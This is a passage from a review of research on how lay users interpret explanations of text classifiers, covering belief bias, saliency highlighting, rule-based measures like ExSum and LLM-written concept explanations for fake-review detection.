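Here $x$ is the input, $c$ is a possible label, $e$ is the explanation on the screen, and $e_c$ is the explanation that people would give for $c$. $P(c \mid x)$ is how likely people think it is, before seeing any explanation, that the model chose $c$. The similarity between $e$ and $e_c$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a classifier called a review fake. The highlights have a similarity of 0.2 to the ones this user would draw for "fake" and 0.6 to the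 ones for "genuine". With $\lambda = 2$, the user's estimate falls to 0.51. But if the classifier highlighted only "my", and the user would have drawn "my" for neither label, both similarities would be 0 and the estimate would stay at 0.7. On this theory, highlights help people least in predicting the label when they mark cues that people would never have thought of.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory by asking some participants to draw the regions of 89 photographs that they considered important, and others to predict the network's labels from its heat maps. The formula's results for each photograph correlated at 0.86 with the second group's answers, and matched them significantly better than did the predictions of people who had seen no heat maps. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people with heat maps did worse than people without them. Yang and colleagues say the theory still needs testing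 on text.

### Belief bias

Belief bias, in its original sense, is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. González and colleagues applied the term to people who expected a model to give the sensible answer despite repeated feedback that it did not. Belief bias affects how people respond to evidence, unlike projection, which concerns what they assume before they have any.

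Psychologists mostly study belief bias with syllogisms. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, and many people accept the argument as valid. In a classic experiment that Trippas and colleagues describe, participants accepted 92% of arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones.

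*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a way to score one person's belief bias. The method pairs each argument whose logic conflicts with its believability with one in which the two agree. An answer counts as biased only if the person gets the conflicting argument wrong and the other right. Researchers could test a classifier's users in the same way, by pairing a word whose weight matches its ordinary meaning with one whose weight does not.

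Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that people do not generally stop reasoning once they like a conclusion, though the two figures of 92% might suggest that they do. Believable conclusions made people more willing to answer "valid", but did not generally make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, although the effect varied with reasoning ability. If the same holds for classifiers, users may accept plausible highlights too readily and still have some ability to tell accurate highlights from inaccurate ones. Researchers can measure that ability only by showing people both kinds.

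In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 participants ten reviews that a RoBERTa model had classified as positive or negative. In five reviews they highlighted the five words with the highest plain-gradient attributions, and in the other five they highlighted random words from outside the top five. The participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly supported the classification. On average they accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations and rejected 2.41 of the five random ones, so they accepted random words about half the time.

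Rahimi and Jain suspect that participants looked at the label and the supposed top words, then found a way to connect them, but they did not ask participants for their reasons. Participants accepted about 80% of the real highlights and 52% of the random ones, so they did distinguish between the two. However, the most common total score was 5 out of 10, which someone would also get by accepting everything. Some of the acceptances may have been reasonable, because a word outside the top five can still affect the output. The model's labels were also probably right in most cases, and some participants may have said yes because they agreed with the label.

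### When an ordinary word points the wrong way

If people rely on their own sense of a word, they should have the most trouble with words whose weight contradicts their ordinary meaning. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) looked for such words in five logistic regressions they had trained on Amazon reviews, one for each product category. "Problems" counted towards a positive review, since satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" counted towards a negative review of car products, since people tend to mention fit when a product does not fit.

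Qu and colleagues gave 300 crowd workers four puzzling words each. For each word, workers judged whether it pointed to a positive or a negative review and listed situations in which a reviewer would use it that way. They also said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to this last question was always yes, because leaving out any of the words made the classifier significantly worse. Fifty workers had no help. The other five groups, also of 50, had one or two of these aids:

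- a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained it
- common phrases that contained it, sorted by sentiment

Without help, workers got the direction right 50% of the time. In 25% of cases they got the direction right and also said that the AI should use the word. Qu and colleagues point out that guessing would have done as well. In the table, "better" means a statistically significant improvement on the group without help:

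| Aid | Direction | Direction, and AI should use the word | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | better | better | no clear change |
| Reviews | no clear change | better | better |
| Phrases | better | no clear change | better |
| Reviews and pie chart | better | better | no clear change |
| Phrases and pie chart | better | better | better |

Someone who relied only on ordinary meaning should do worse than chance on words like "problems". But the four words could also include some with no obvious leaning, and Qu and colleagues report one figure for both kinds. The 50% may therefore combine systematic mistakes on words like "problems" with guesses on the others.

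Workers who saw only the pie chart became better at naming the direction and more willing to let the AI use the word, but no better at listing situations that would justify it. They also did not find the system more understandable or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that statistics alone may lead people to accept superficially that a model is right. That is a fair concern about trust, but a user can know that a classifier counts "problems" towards "positive" without knowing why. Workers with the pie chart did well when tested on that knowledge, which suggests that people will give up an intuition about a word when they see simple counts. But the test was easy, because the chart more or less showed them the direction while they were answering.

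Qu and colleagues asked whether the AI *should* use the word "problems", so a worker who answered no may have believed that the classifier did use it and disapproved. The grader also checked each situation against the direction the worker had chosen, not against the classifier, so a worker who wrongly chose "negative" could still get full marks by listing complaints that mention problems. The last column therefore measures how well workers could argue for their answer, whether or not it was right.

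### Written explanations and integrated gradients

None of these experiments compares the features people state in their own words with the words that affect a model's output. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) comes closest. Its explanations came from an existing collection on natural language inference. Each writer received a passage and a label, such as "does not follow", and tried to write a sentence that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. If the model did misclassify it, the writer explained why the label was right and why they thought the model had failed.

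In an invented example, the passage is "Anna's brother sold the bakery in 1998" and the new sentence is "Anna sold the bakery". The model wrongly answers that the second follows from the first. The writer explains that it was her brother, and that the model probably just matched "sold" and "bakery". Prasad and colleagues' simplest measure gives 1 to every word of the input that also occurs in the explanation and 0 to every other word. Function words such as "the" always get 0. The researchers then take the integrated-gradients attribution of each word, drop its sign, and correlate the two lists. For five of the words, the lists might look like this:

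| Word | Occurs in the explanation | Size of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0.30 |
| brother | 1 | 0.05 |
| sold | 1 | 0.25 |
| bakery | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1998 | 0 | 0.10 |

The correlation is exactly 0, although the writer was largely right about what misled the model. The writer mentioned "brother" as the reason why the label is correct, not as something the model used. If "brother" were scored 0, the correlation would be 0.58. Prasad and colleagues could not separate what writers said about the correct label from what they said about the model, and they recommend that future researchers collect the two separately.

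Some correlation can arise for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation, for instance if a model always gives high attributions to words in certain positions. Prasad and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with an explanation that someone had written for a different example, and subtracted the result:

$$\Delta A = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big[\operatorname{arctanh} r - \operatorname{arctanh} r_{\text{random}}\big]\Big)$$

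Here $r$ is the correlation for the right explanation, $r_{\text{random}}$ is the correlation for the random one, and $D$ is the set of examples. The arctanh function stretches the correlations so that averaging them is statistically sound, and tanh converts the average back into a correlation.

Word overlap misses pronouns and paraphrases. As a check, three of the researchers read 60 of the explanations and marked the words that they thought each writer had in mind. These are the scores on both measures, with each model's accuracy on the task:

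| Model | Word overlap | Researchers' reading | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.21 | 0.39 | 48% |
| BERT-large | 0.18 | 0.27 | 49% |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.17 | 0.33 | 52% |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.07 | 0.20 | 58% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.11 | 0.31 | 50% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.04 | 0.21 | 55% |
| Recurrent network | 0.12 | 0.29 | 40% |
| Bag of words | 0.01 | 0.04 | 36% |

A third measure, which relied on further models trained on the explanations, gave 0.11 for BERT-base and 0.06 or less for the rest.

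The writers' explanations matched most of the models only slightly better than random explanations did. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the attributions, and one of 0.39 for about 15%. The higher scores from the researchers' reading suggest that word overlap missed much of what the writers meant. In each family, the larger model matched the explanations less well than the smaller one. Later and larger models may therefore be even further from what people expect, but six models are too few to tell.

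The bag-of-words model was right 36% of the time on a task with three labels, where guessing would give about 33%, so it had hardly learned anything that a writer could have described. Its score of 0.01 therefore does not mean that people understand simple classifiers worst.

The study has other limits as evidence about text classifiers. Natural language inference depends on how two sentences relate, which may be harder to put into words than what makes one review positive. Prasad and colleagues used only examples that the models got wrong, so the scores do not cover the words behind correct answers. The writers were trying to fool whichever model they were given, but the researchers later trained eight models and scored the explanations against those. In the procedure Prasad and colleagues describe, writers learned whether they had fooled the model but saw no attributions, so the results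 concern beliefs that people form without seeing explanations of the model.

The results are also only indirect evidence of projection. What people wrote did not match the attributions, but they could have been guessing badly rather than describing their own method. Part of each explanation did describe the writer's own method, but only because the instructions were to explain why the label was right.

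### People's own reasons vary

If users name the features they would use themselves, users who would use different features will give different answers. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) had 332 crowd workers label the same ten film reviews as positive or negative, and most of the workers also selected the words that supported their answer. The study did not involve a classifier. Workers agreed almost perfectly on the labels, but their agreement on the words was only about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Nearly everyone chose the same few words, such as "worst" in a short negative review, and their other choices varied.

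The six sets of instructions that Sullivan and colleagues tried made little difference. The interface mattered much more. The median worker who could drag the mouse across several words selected 14.2% of the text. The median was 5.7% when workers had to click each word, and 4.5% when the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". Half of the workers who could drag selected the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen", compared with one in six of those who had to click and one in eighteen of those who had to click and were asked only for "words".

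The same would presumably happen if researchers asked users which words a classifier uses. Suppose a classifier reacts only to "worst". A user who clicks on that word scores one out of one, while a user with the same belief who drags across a five-word phrase containing it scores one out of five.

Some groups also selected words that supported the opposite label. In two of these groups, more than 70% of workers used the same word at least once to support both labels. For example, "not very interesting" supported "negative" and "interesting" on its own supported "positive". Neither a plain list of words nor word ratings could record this.

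The low agreement makes projection harder to test, because there is no single human method to compare users' answers with. When Sullivan and colleagues compared groups of three workers who had different instructions, the groups' choices correlated at only about 0.6. With 18 workers per group, the correlation was above 0.9, but an average over 18 people describes a typical reader, not the individual user whose beliefs are being tested. Researchers would have to ask each user which words they would rely on themselves before asking which words the classifier uses, much as He and colleagues did with economic choices.

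### The missing test

A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which researchers asked lay users to list a text classifier's features and scored the lists against sensitivity. The closest is still a 2020 paper by Prasad and colleagues, who considered asking people which words would change the prediction most if blanked out, but thought the question too hard for most non-experts. That may be too pessimistic, since participants in Kulesza and colleagues' mail test gave reasons that a grader could mark.

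## The view that users misread and overgeneralise correct explanations

Some researchers argue that a user with no strong belief about a classifier can form a false one even from highlights that are correct in every detail. The user may misjudge how important a highlighted word is, because other properties of the word affect how strong the highlight looks. Or the user may read each highlight correctly but assume that it also applies to texts where it does not. If these researchers are right, making explanation methods more accurate will not prevent all false beliefs, because some come from how users interpret correct explanations.

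### Reading importance from a colour

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested the first possibility with 50 crowd workers. Each worker saw 150 short sentences from English reviews, presented as the input to an AI system that judges sentiment. Words had a red background, and a deeper red meant greater importance. Workers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. There was no model, and the researchers chose the shades at random for each worker, so long words were no redder on average than short ones. If workers had gone by colour alone, their ratings would not have depended on other properties of the words.

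Among words of the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Ratings were lower in long sentences and increased as workers progressed through the experiment. Words that were among the palest in their sentence got lower ratings than their shade alone would explain, which suggests that people compare colours with each other and not with a fixed scale. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings, an effect that looks more like belief bias than a visual illusion. One worker gave a red full stop a 3 and commented that it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

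Schuff and colleagues ran two more studies. In one, 25 German speakers rated German sentences for a supposed fact-checking system, again with random colours. In the other, 60 new crowd workers rated English reviews whose colours came from integrated gradients on a real sentiment model. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on ratings when people saw ordinary highlights:

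| Property | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes |
| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| Order in the experiment | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the shade in its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |

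Only word length had an effect in all three studies. Most of the effects are hard to sum up in one number, because the researchers fitted a curve for each property. Capital letters are an exception. In the German study, writing a word entirely in capitals raised its rating by about one point out of seven, though the estimate is very uncertain. The increase was 1.9 units on the statistical model's underlying scale, where moving from one rating to the next takes between 1.3 and 2.1 units. Capitalising only the first letter raised the rating by about a quarter of a point. Colour had by far the largest effect in the first study, so these distortions are unlikely to make a pale word seem more important than a dark one. They matter more when several words have similar shades.

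Still, some of the cues that users most need to notice are short, such as "my" in the hotel reviews. If "my" and "luxury" had the same shade, a reader would probably rate "luxury" as more important because it is longer and carries more sentiment. Some workers also treated very pale highlights as no highlight. A word that gets a faint highlight in hundreds of reviews may affect the classifier's predictions a good deal without any user noticing the word.

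### Two attempts at a correction

The 60 workers in the third study saw 50 sentences in each of three displays. One display used the ordinary highlighting. Another replaced the colours with a bar chart, with bars of equal width for all words, whatever their length. The bar chart removed the effect of word length, as the researchers had expected, but not the effect of rank. They had expected the effect of rank to disappear too, because bars have a visible top and bottom to judge against.

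The third display kept the colours but adjusted them in advance. Schuff and colleagues used the statistical model from their first study to predict how important a word with properties $x$ would seem at colour strength $s$. They then subtracted the prediction for a reference word of the same colour:

$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $u$ is the predicted impression and $b$ is the bias. If $b$ is positive, the word will seem too important, so the program makes it paler. If $b$ is negative, the program makes it redder. Changing one word's colour changes the ranks of the others, so the program goes through the sentence many times.

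The correction worked poorly. Schuff and colleagues report that it removed the effect of order, but that effect was not statistically significant under ordinary highlighting, so there may have been little to remove. Word length still affected ratings about as much, though in a different way. Sentence length, sentiment and capital letters had no significant effect under ordinary highlighting, but they did after the correction. This is probably because the researchers had calibrated the correction on random colours. Correcting for a distortion that did not recur with real attributions would have created a new one. The bar chart needs no calibration, so it is the safer choice, at least for word length.

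### Neighbouring words

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. They used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking system. The analysis covers 64 crowd workers who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values from a real model. The researchers distinguished neighbouring words that belong to the same phrase, such as "New" and "York", from those that are only adjacent. To count as a phrase, two words had to form a grammatical unit in the sentence and occur together unusually often in a large collection of text.

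When the colours were random, people rated a word closer to the importance shown for the word on its left if both were in the same phrase. If "New" was deep red, people rated a moderately red "York" as more important than they would otherwise. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a word looked less important beside an unrelated word in deep red. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people take in a phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words with each other. Psychologists have found a similar difference in other kinds of judgement.

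The evidence for the exact pattern is weak. Two of the three significant results with random colours were only just significant (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049), and none of those three effects was significant with SHAP values. In the SHAP group, the only neighbouring words with a significant effect were those on the right in the same phrase, which had made no difference with random colours. Jacovi and colleagues think this may be because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other, but the SHAP group was also smaller. They describe their study as a proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting. The effect of word length appeared in both groups and is now the best supported of these distortions.

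The researchers propose to stop showing importance word by word. That would help with phrases like "not great", which readers have to interpret as a whole. But it would not prevent users from overgeneralising, which can happen even if they read every highlight as intended.

### From one highlight to a general belief

A user who sees "husband" highlighted in one review wants to know what the classifier will do with the next review that mentions a husband. In a bag-of-words logistic regression explained by SHAP, the word has the same effect in both reviews. In the invented hotel-review classifier, for example, "husband" gets a SHAP value of 0.72 in every review that contains it. The user would be wrong only if they extended this to other words, for instance by assuming that "wife" has the same effect, because the model learns a separate weight for each word. With a BERT-type model, the value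 of the same word changes from text to text, so the user cannot safely assume even that "husband" will have the same effect in the next review.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, devised a way to measure how far such generalisations hold. They write a belief as a rule with two parts. One part, $a$, determines which words the rule applies to: $a(u)$ is 1 if it applies to word $u$ in a given text and 0 otherwise. The other part, $b$, gives the range in which the attributions of those words should fall. Three numbers then describe the rule. Coverage is the share of all words to which it applies:

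$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{U}\,[a(U)]$$

$U$ is a word drawn at random, by first picking a text and then a word in it. Validity is the share of the covered words whose actual attribution, $e(U)$, lies in the predicted range:

$$\nu = \mathbb{E}_{U \mid a(U)=1}\,\big[\mathbb{1}\{e(U) \in b(U)\}\big]$$

A rule can reach 100% validity by allowing every possible value, and then it tells the user nothing. The third number, sharpness, penalises this:

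$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{U \mid a(U)=1}\,\big[1 - P_E(b(U))\big]$$

$P_E(b(U))$ is the chance that the attribution of a random word of any kind would fall in the range. The full definition excludes the word's own value from the range, so that very common values, such as zero, do not lower a rule's score. One minus the sharpness is therefore how often the rule would be right by luck.

### "Memorable" and "the"

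Zhou and colleagues applied this to a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with about 96% accuracy. They scaled all SHAP values so that the largest absolute value in the data was 1. In one positive review, "memorable" had a value of 0.48 and "for" had a value of −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model gives great weight to very positive words and ignores stop words (grammatical words such as "for" and "the").

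As a rule, the first half of this belief says that words more positive than "memorable" have values between 0.48 and 1. To decide which words are more positive, the researchers used sentiment scores that come with the data. The rule applies to 1.6% of words and is right for 3.1% of them. Zhou and colleagues then widened the range until the rule was right about 90% of the time:

| Predicted SHAP value | Validity | Sharpness | Right by luck |
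|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

The wider rule means little more than that very positive words do not count against a positive classification. This may be partly because the SHAP values in a text add up to a fixed total. "Memorable" can get a large value if it is the only word of praise, but if a sentence has three such words, the value is divided among them.

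The 3.1% figure refutes a belief that few readers would hold. It is also about 15 times what chance would give, so very positive words get high values far more often than other words. A reader who concluded only that strongly positive words count towards "positive" would have been nearly right. Zhou and colleagues later tested a rule like this, with a range of 0.01 to 1, and it held for 92% of the words it covered. However, a user cannot tell from one review how much such words count.

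The belief that stop words have little effect held for only 64% of them, whose SHAP values fell between −0.05 and 0.05, while the rest had a noticeable effect. To cover 90% of stop words, the range had to widen to about −0.07 to 0.12 on average. Zhou and colleagues found that the model leans towards "negative" when SHAP masks stop words and leaves a sentence ungrammatical, so the values partly reflect how the model treats ungrammatical sentences. This finding does not settle whether SHAP is faithful in such cases.

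### Beliefs formed from a few texts

A careful user would look at more than one text. Zhou and colleagues simulated users who read 1, 10 or 30 explained texts and form rules in one of three ways. The first starts from a prior belief and adjusts it. The second has no prior belief and uses the range of the middle 90% of observed values. The third keeps a separate range for every word. The table shows how valid their rules are on new texts. For random texts, it gives the average over five draws.

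| Rule | 1 random text | 10 random texts | 30 random texts | 30 varied texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words, prior belief | 63% | 71% | 66% | 64% |
| Positive words, observed range | 45% | 75% | 82% | 88% |
| Stop words, prior belief | 58% | 56% | 57% | 50% |
| Stop words, observed range | 73% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Each word separately | 41% | 68% | 78% | 73% |

The rules based only on observation improve as the simulated user reads more texts, while the rules that start from a prior belief hardly improve. This follows from how the researchers built the rules. For stop words, the user expects values between −0.05 and 0.05 and averages those limits with the observed ones. If the observed values ran from −0.15 to 0.25, the rule would allow −0.10 to 0.15. However many texts the user reads, half the weight stays on the original belief. For positive words, the user assumes that words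 with above-average sentiment have above-average SHAP values. Reading more texts improves the estimates of the two averages, but the user never questions the assumption that connects them.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong prior beliefs can lead people astray, but their own measure of sharpness complicates this. After 30 random texts, the prior-belief rule for positive words was right 66% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. The rule based on observation was right 82% of the time, but its range was so wide that chance would have given 74%. Relative to chance, the user with a prior belief had learned more about positive words, and the two were about level on stop words. The prior beliefs in this simulation were therefore of some use, even though they were too confident.

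Nor did it help much to choose the texts for variety. Zhou and colleagues used submodular pick, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues had introduced along with LIME. It first gives each word $j$ an overall importance

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the word's attribution in text $i$. It then picks texts one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most importance from words not yet covered. A text that only repeats words from earlier picks adds nothing, so the user sees many different words. For the user with a separate range for each word, 30 varied texts covered 57% of the words in new texts, compared with 51% for random ones.

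But those rules were right less often, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to too few examples of common words. A user who sees "film" once learns one value for it and cannot tell how much that value varies. Submodular pick avoids the repetition that would show this. Variety did help with the observed range for positive words, though mainly because the range became wider. It could not help the users with prior beliefs, whose problem was how they used the examples.

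The word-by-word user also ended up with more than 500 rules after 30 texts, too many for a person to make sense of, and similar words had very different ranges. Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules, using software that helped them set the ranges. Together, the nine rules covered every word and were right 89% of the time on new texts, compared with about 74% by chance. Some rules were much more informative than others. For example, strongly negative adjectives almost always had a clearly negative value, while positive words were much less predictable.

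The researchers also studied a second model, a BERT that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They compared their rules with a list of typical LIME values for more than 2,000 words. The list covered 82% of the words in new questions and was right for 84% of those. Eleven rules of about the same sharpness covered all the words and were right 90% of the time. Several of the rules depended on whether a word occurs in both questions, which a list of single words can't express.

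### What ExSum does not measure

Zhou and colleagues tested beliefs they had written themselves, including those of the simulated users, and no lay user took part. If a user says that the classifier "likes positive words", a researcher could turn this into a rule that is right 3% of the time or 92% of the time, depending on the numbers chosen. The results show that certain beliefs would be false if people held them and that a few examples are not enough to support precise beliefs, but they do not show which beliefs people actually form.

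The rules also describe attributions, since a rule is valid if it predicts the SHAP or LIME values. No one deleted or replaced words to check the model's response independently.

### Inferring what an explanation leaves out

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) studied 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree that predicted the risk of a disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), rather than from text. The researchers chose these simple models so that every explanation would be exactly right and any mistake would have to come from the reader.

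Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something it left out, for which the right answer was always "cannot infer". For example, a bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall but not the direction of its effect, so participants could not tell from it whether a higher BMI raises the predicted risk. The equivalent for a text classifier would be a list of important words that includes "Chicago" and "location" but doesn't show that they point to opposite labels.

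Participants judged what the explanations showed correctly 85% of the time with a plot of how two measurements affect the prediction, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a sentence describing the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and 50% with the model itself, shown as an equation or a tree. They did worse on what the explanations left out, reaching at most 39%, with the sentence about the smallest change. Guessing among three answers would give 33%. People who did well on what was shown did no better than others on what was left out. With the bar chart and the model itself, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one.

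Two features of the test may exaggerate the problem. Participants chose "cannot infer" for only 1.9 of the eight statements on average, although it was correct for four, and some may have seen choosing it as admitting that they had not understood. A conclusion that goes beyond the explanation can also still be true of the model. Someone who said that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk was probably drawing on general knowledge, and a model trained on real patients may well behave that way. Xuan and colleagues measured whether people know the limits of an explanation, which is not quite the same as whether they hold false beliefs about the model. They also cite an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people drew conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single predictions, which is closer to the case of "memorable".

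A follow-up, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), suggests how people come to make such inferences. The researchers interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Participants generally read the explanations correctly when the explanations contained the answer. Otherwise, they often made up a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked and inferred an answer from that. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. The researchers then built a chatbot that describes what the current explanation covers, explains why an inference does not follow from it, and supplies another explanation that answers the question. In an online test with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported inferences, both with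 SHAP values and with a chart of how the score changes as one feature varies. It would be easy to add and test a similar note beside a highlighted review, saying that the same word may count differently in the next one.

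## The view that explanations should use concepts people already hold

Some researchers think that explanations should use concepts people already have instead of highlighting words, even when a note accompanies the highlights. Someone judging a review asks whether the story is coherent, whether the amount of detail is natural and whether the writer is trying to sell something, and none of these is a property of a single word. On this view, a highlight on "my" can be correct but useless, because readers can't connect it with anything they know about fake reviews.

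In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues apply this view to detecting fake product reviews. They accept that highlighting words works for tasks such as sentiment classification, where certain words go with each label. But they expect the highlighted words to look arbitrary to shoppers when the task is spotting fake reviews, because fake and genuine reviews share much of their vocabulary. They also argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help people make sense of a decision.

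The argument for using familiar concepts is more convincing about readers than about classifiers. Ott and colleagues' classifier distinguished fake hotel reviews from genuine ones by adding up weights, so the wording did differ, though in ways that few readers would notice. If a classifier relies on such differences, an explanation based on tone and coherence will be easy to follow but wrong.

### From ten interviews to two prompts

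Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people, all with university degrees, who thought aloud while they judged genuine and fake reviews. The interviews produced this list of cues:

| Cue | What interviewees took it to mean |
|---|---|
| Short, plain wording | Genuine |
| Long or elaborate description | Fake |
| Both strengths and weaknesses | Genuine |
| Emotion | Genuine if natural, fake if exaggerated |
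| Repeated recommendations, promotional tone | Fake |
| Photographs | Genuine if casual, fake if staged |
| Contradictions, irrelevant stories | Fake |

The interviewees knew that these cues could fail. One had believed fake reviews are long and polished, but dropped the idea after learning how some reviews had been classified.

The researchers then wrote two prompts for ChatGPT 5.0. The first asked it to label a review as real or fake using cues such as language style, detail, emotional tone and consistency. It also had to explain what at least two or three cues suggest to a reader and why they influenced the label. The second prompt included this answer but not the review, and asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for a shopper in a hurry.

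There was no trained classifier to explain. ChatGPT chose the label and gave the reasons in the same answer. Naveed and colleagues say they did not intend the prompt to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. They also acknowledge that they did not assess faithfulness, meaning whether the cues ChatGPT named affected its labels.

### Side by side with highlighted words

The researchers showed 166 online shoppers six reviews, each with ChatGPT's explanation and a version with highlighted words. The highlights came from a different classifier, through layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a network's output back through its layers to the input words. Participants compared the two explanations on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (ChatGPT's text much better):

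| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

The preference is clear, but the six ratings mostly measure a single thing, which is how much participants liked the text overall. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and all the ratings except mental effort were closely related. One of the understandability questions asked which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. Participants evidently felt they had learned how the system worked, but the study did not test whether they had.

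The ratings also can't show that the interviews were worth doing, because people may prefer sentences to coloured words. Some participants complained that the highlights came without reasons. A third version, in which ChatGPT explained its label without the list of cues, would have separated the effect of the cues from the effect of using sentences.

The explanations themselves give some reason for doubt. ChatGPT treated the typo "there claws" in a review of a cat tree and a misspelling in a review of a laptop case as signs of a real customer. But in a toy review that it labelled fake, it counted awkward grammar and punctuation as a warning sign. It may distinguish between kinds of error, but a shopper who read all three explanations would not know how it would treat errors in another review.

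The explanation for labeling an e-book review "fake" was mistaken. It cited the lack of any mention of the Kindle's screen or battery, although the product was a book. The review also repeats "They are in the bar" many times, which may well have been enough for the label. Without a test, nobody can tell which of these reasons affected the result.

### Confirming a false belief

Critics object that an explanation built from users' own cues can confirm a false belief. Suppose a shopper believes that contradictions give fake reviews away, but the classifier actually reacts to the word "my". An explanation that points out a contradiction will seem right to the shopper and make them more confident without informing them better, whereas highlighting "my" would at least surprise them. Belief bias adds to the risk, because people accept plausible explanations more readily.

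Naveed and colleagues recognise that persuasive explanations can mislead, and they propose testing how well explanations fit both the model and the evidence in the text. In one of their examples, ChatGPT called a review of gym gloves fake partly because the reviewer said both that they had used the gloves for a couple of months and that they had not used them yet. A researcher could delete one of these claims and ask ChatGPT to label the review again, many times. If it answered "fake" just as often, the contradiction was not needed for the label, although it might still matter in a review with fewer other faults.

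Giving the language model the attributions is another way to keep its prose tied to the model being explained. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) sent GPT-4o SHAP values and charts, with descriptions of each feature and of the model's purpose. Their model predicts liver disease from laboratory results and demographic data, not from text. Five laypeople rated how well they understood the explanations, from 1 to 5. Their average was 1.55 for the chart alone, 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with text that used the descriptions. Two doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2.

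These are ratings of perceived understanding from seven people, and Dwiyanti and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. GPT-4o's text also went beyond the SHAP values. It described one patient's high level of a liver enzyme as "possibly due to alcohol use", which is medically reasonable but could lead a reader to conclude that the model being explained takes drinking into account. Beside a chart of average importance, the text explained what high levels of each enzyme mean for the liver. Such a chart does not show the direction of an effect, so GPT-4o made the same kind of unsupported inference as Xuan and colleagues' participants.

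### Building the concepts into the classifier

Defenders of concepts can answer the objection better by pointing to classifiers built to use only certain concepts, since an explanation that names those concepts describes the actual calculation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* that concepts found in a finished model don't guarantee this, because the model wasn't trained with them.

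Their classifier uses RoBERTa to encode the text. Twenty concepts then compete for each word, so that most words belong mainly to one or a few of them. The classifier adds up the attention that each concept receives and uses only these totals:

$$t_m = \sum_{l} A_{m,l}, \qquad \hat{y}_k = \sum_m W_{k,m}\, t_m$$

$A_{m,l}$ is concept $m$'s attention on word $l$, $t_m$ is the concept's total, and $W_{k,m}$ is its weight towards label $k$. Suppose that in a beer review, praise of the aroma has a total of 2.0 and a weight of +0.5 towards "positive", while complaints about a thin body have a total of 1.5 and a weight of −0.8. Multiplying each total by its weight gives contributions of 1.0 and −1.2, which together lower the score for "positive" by 0.2.

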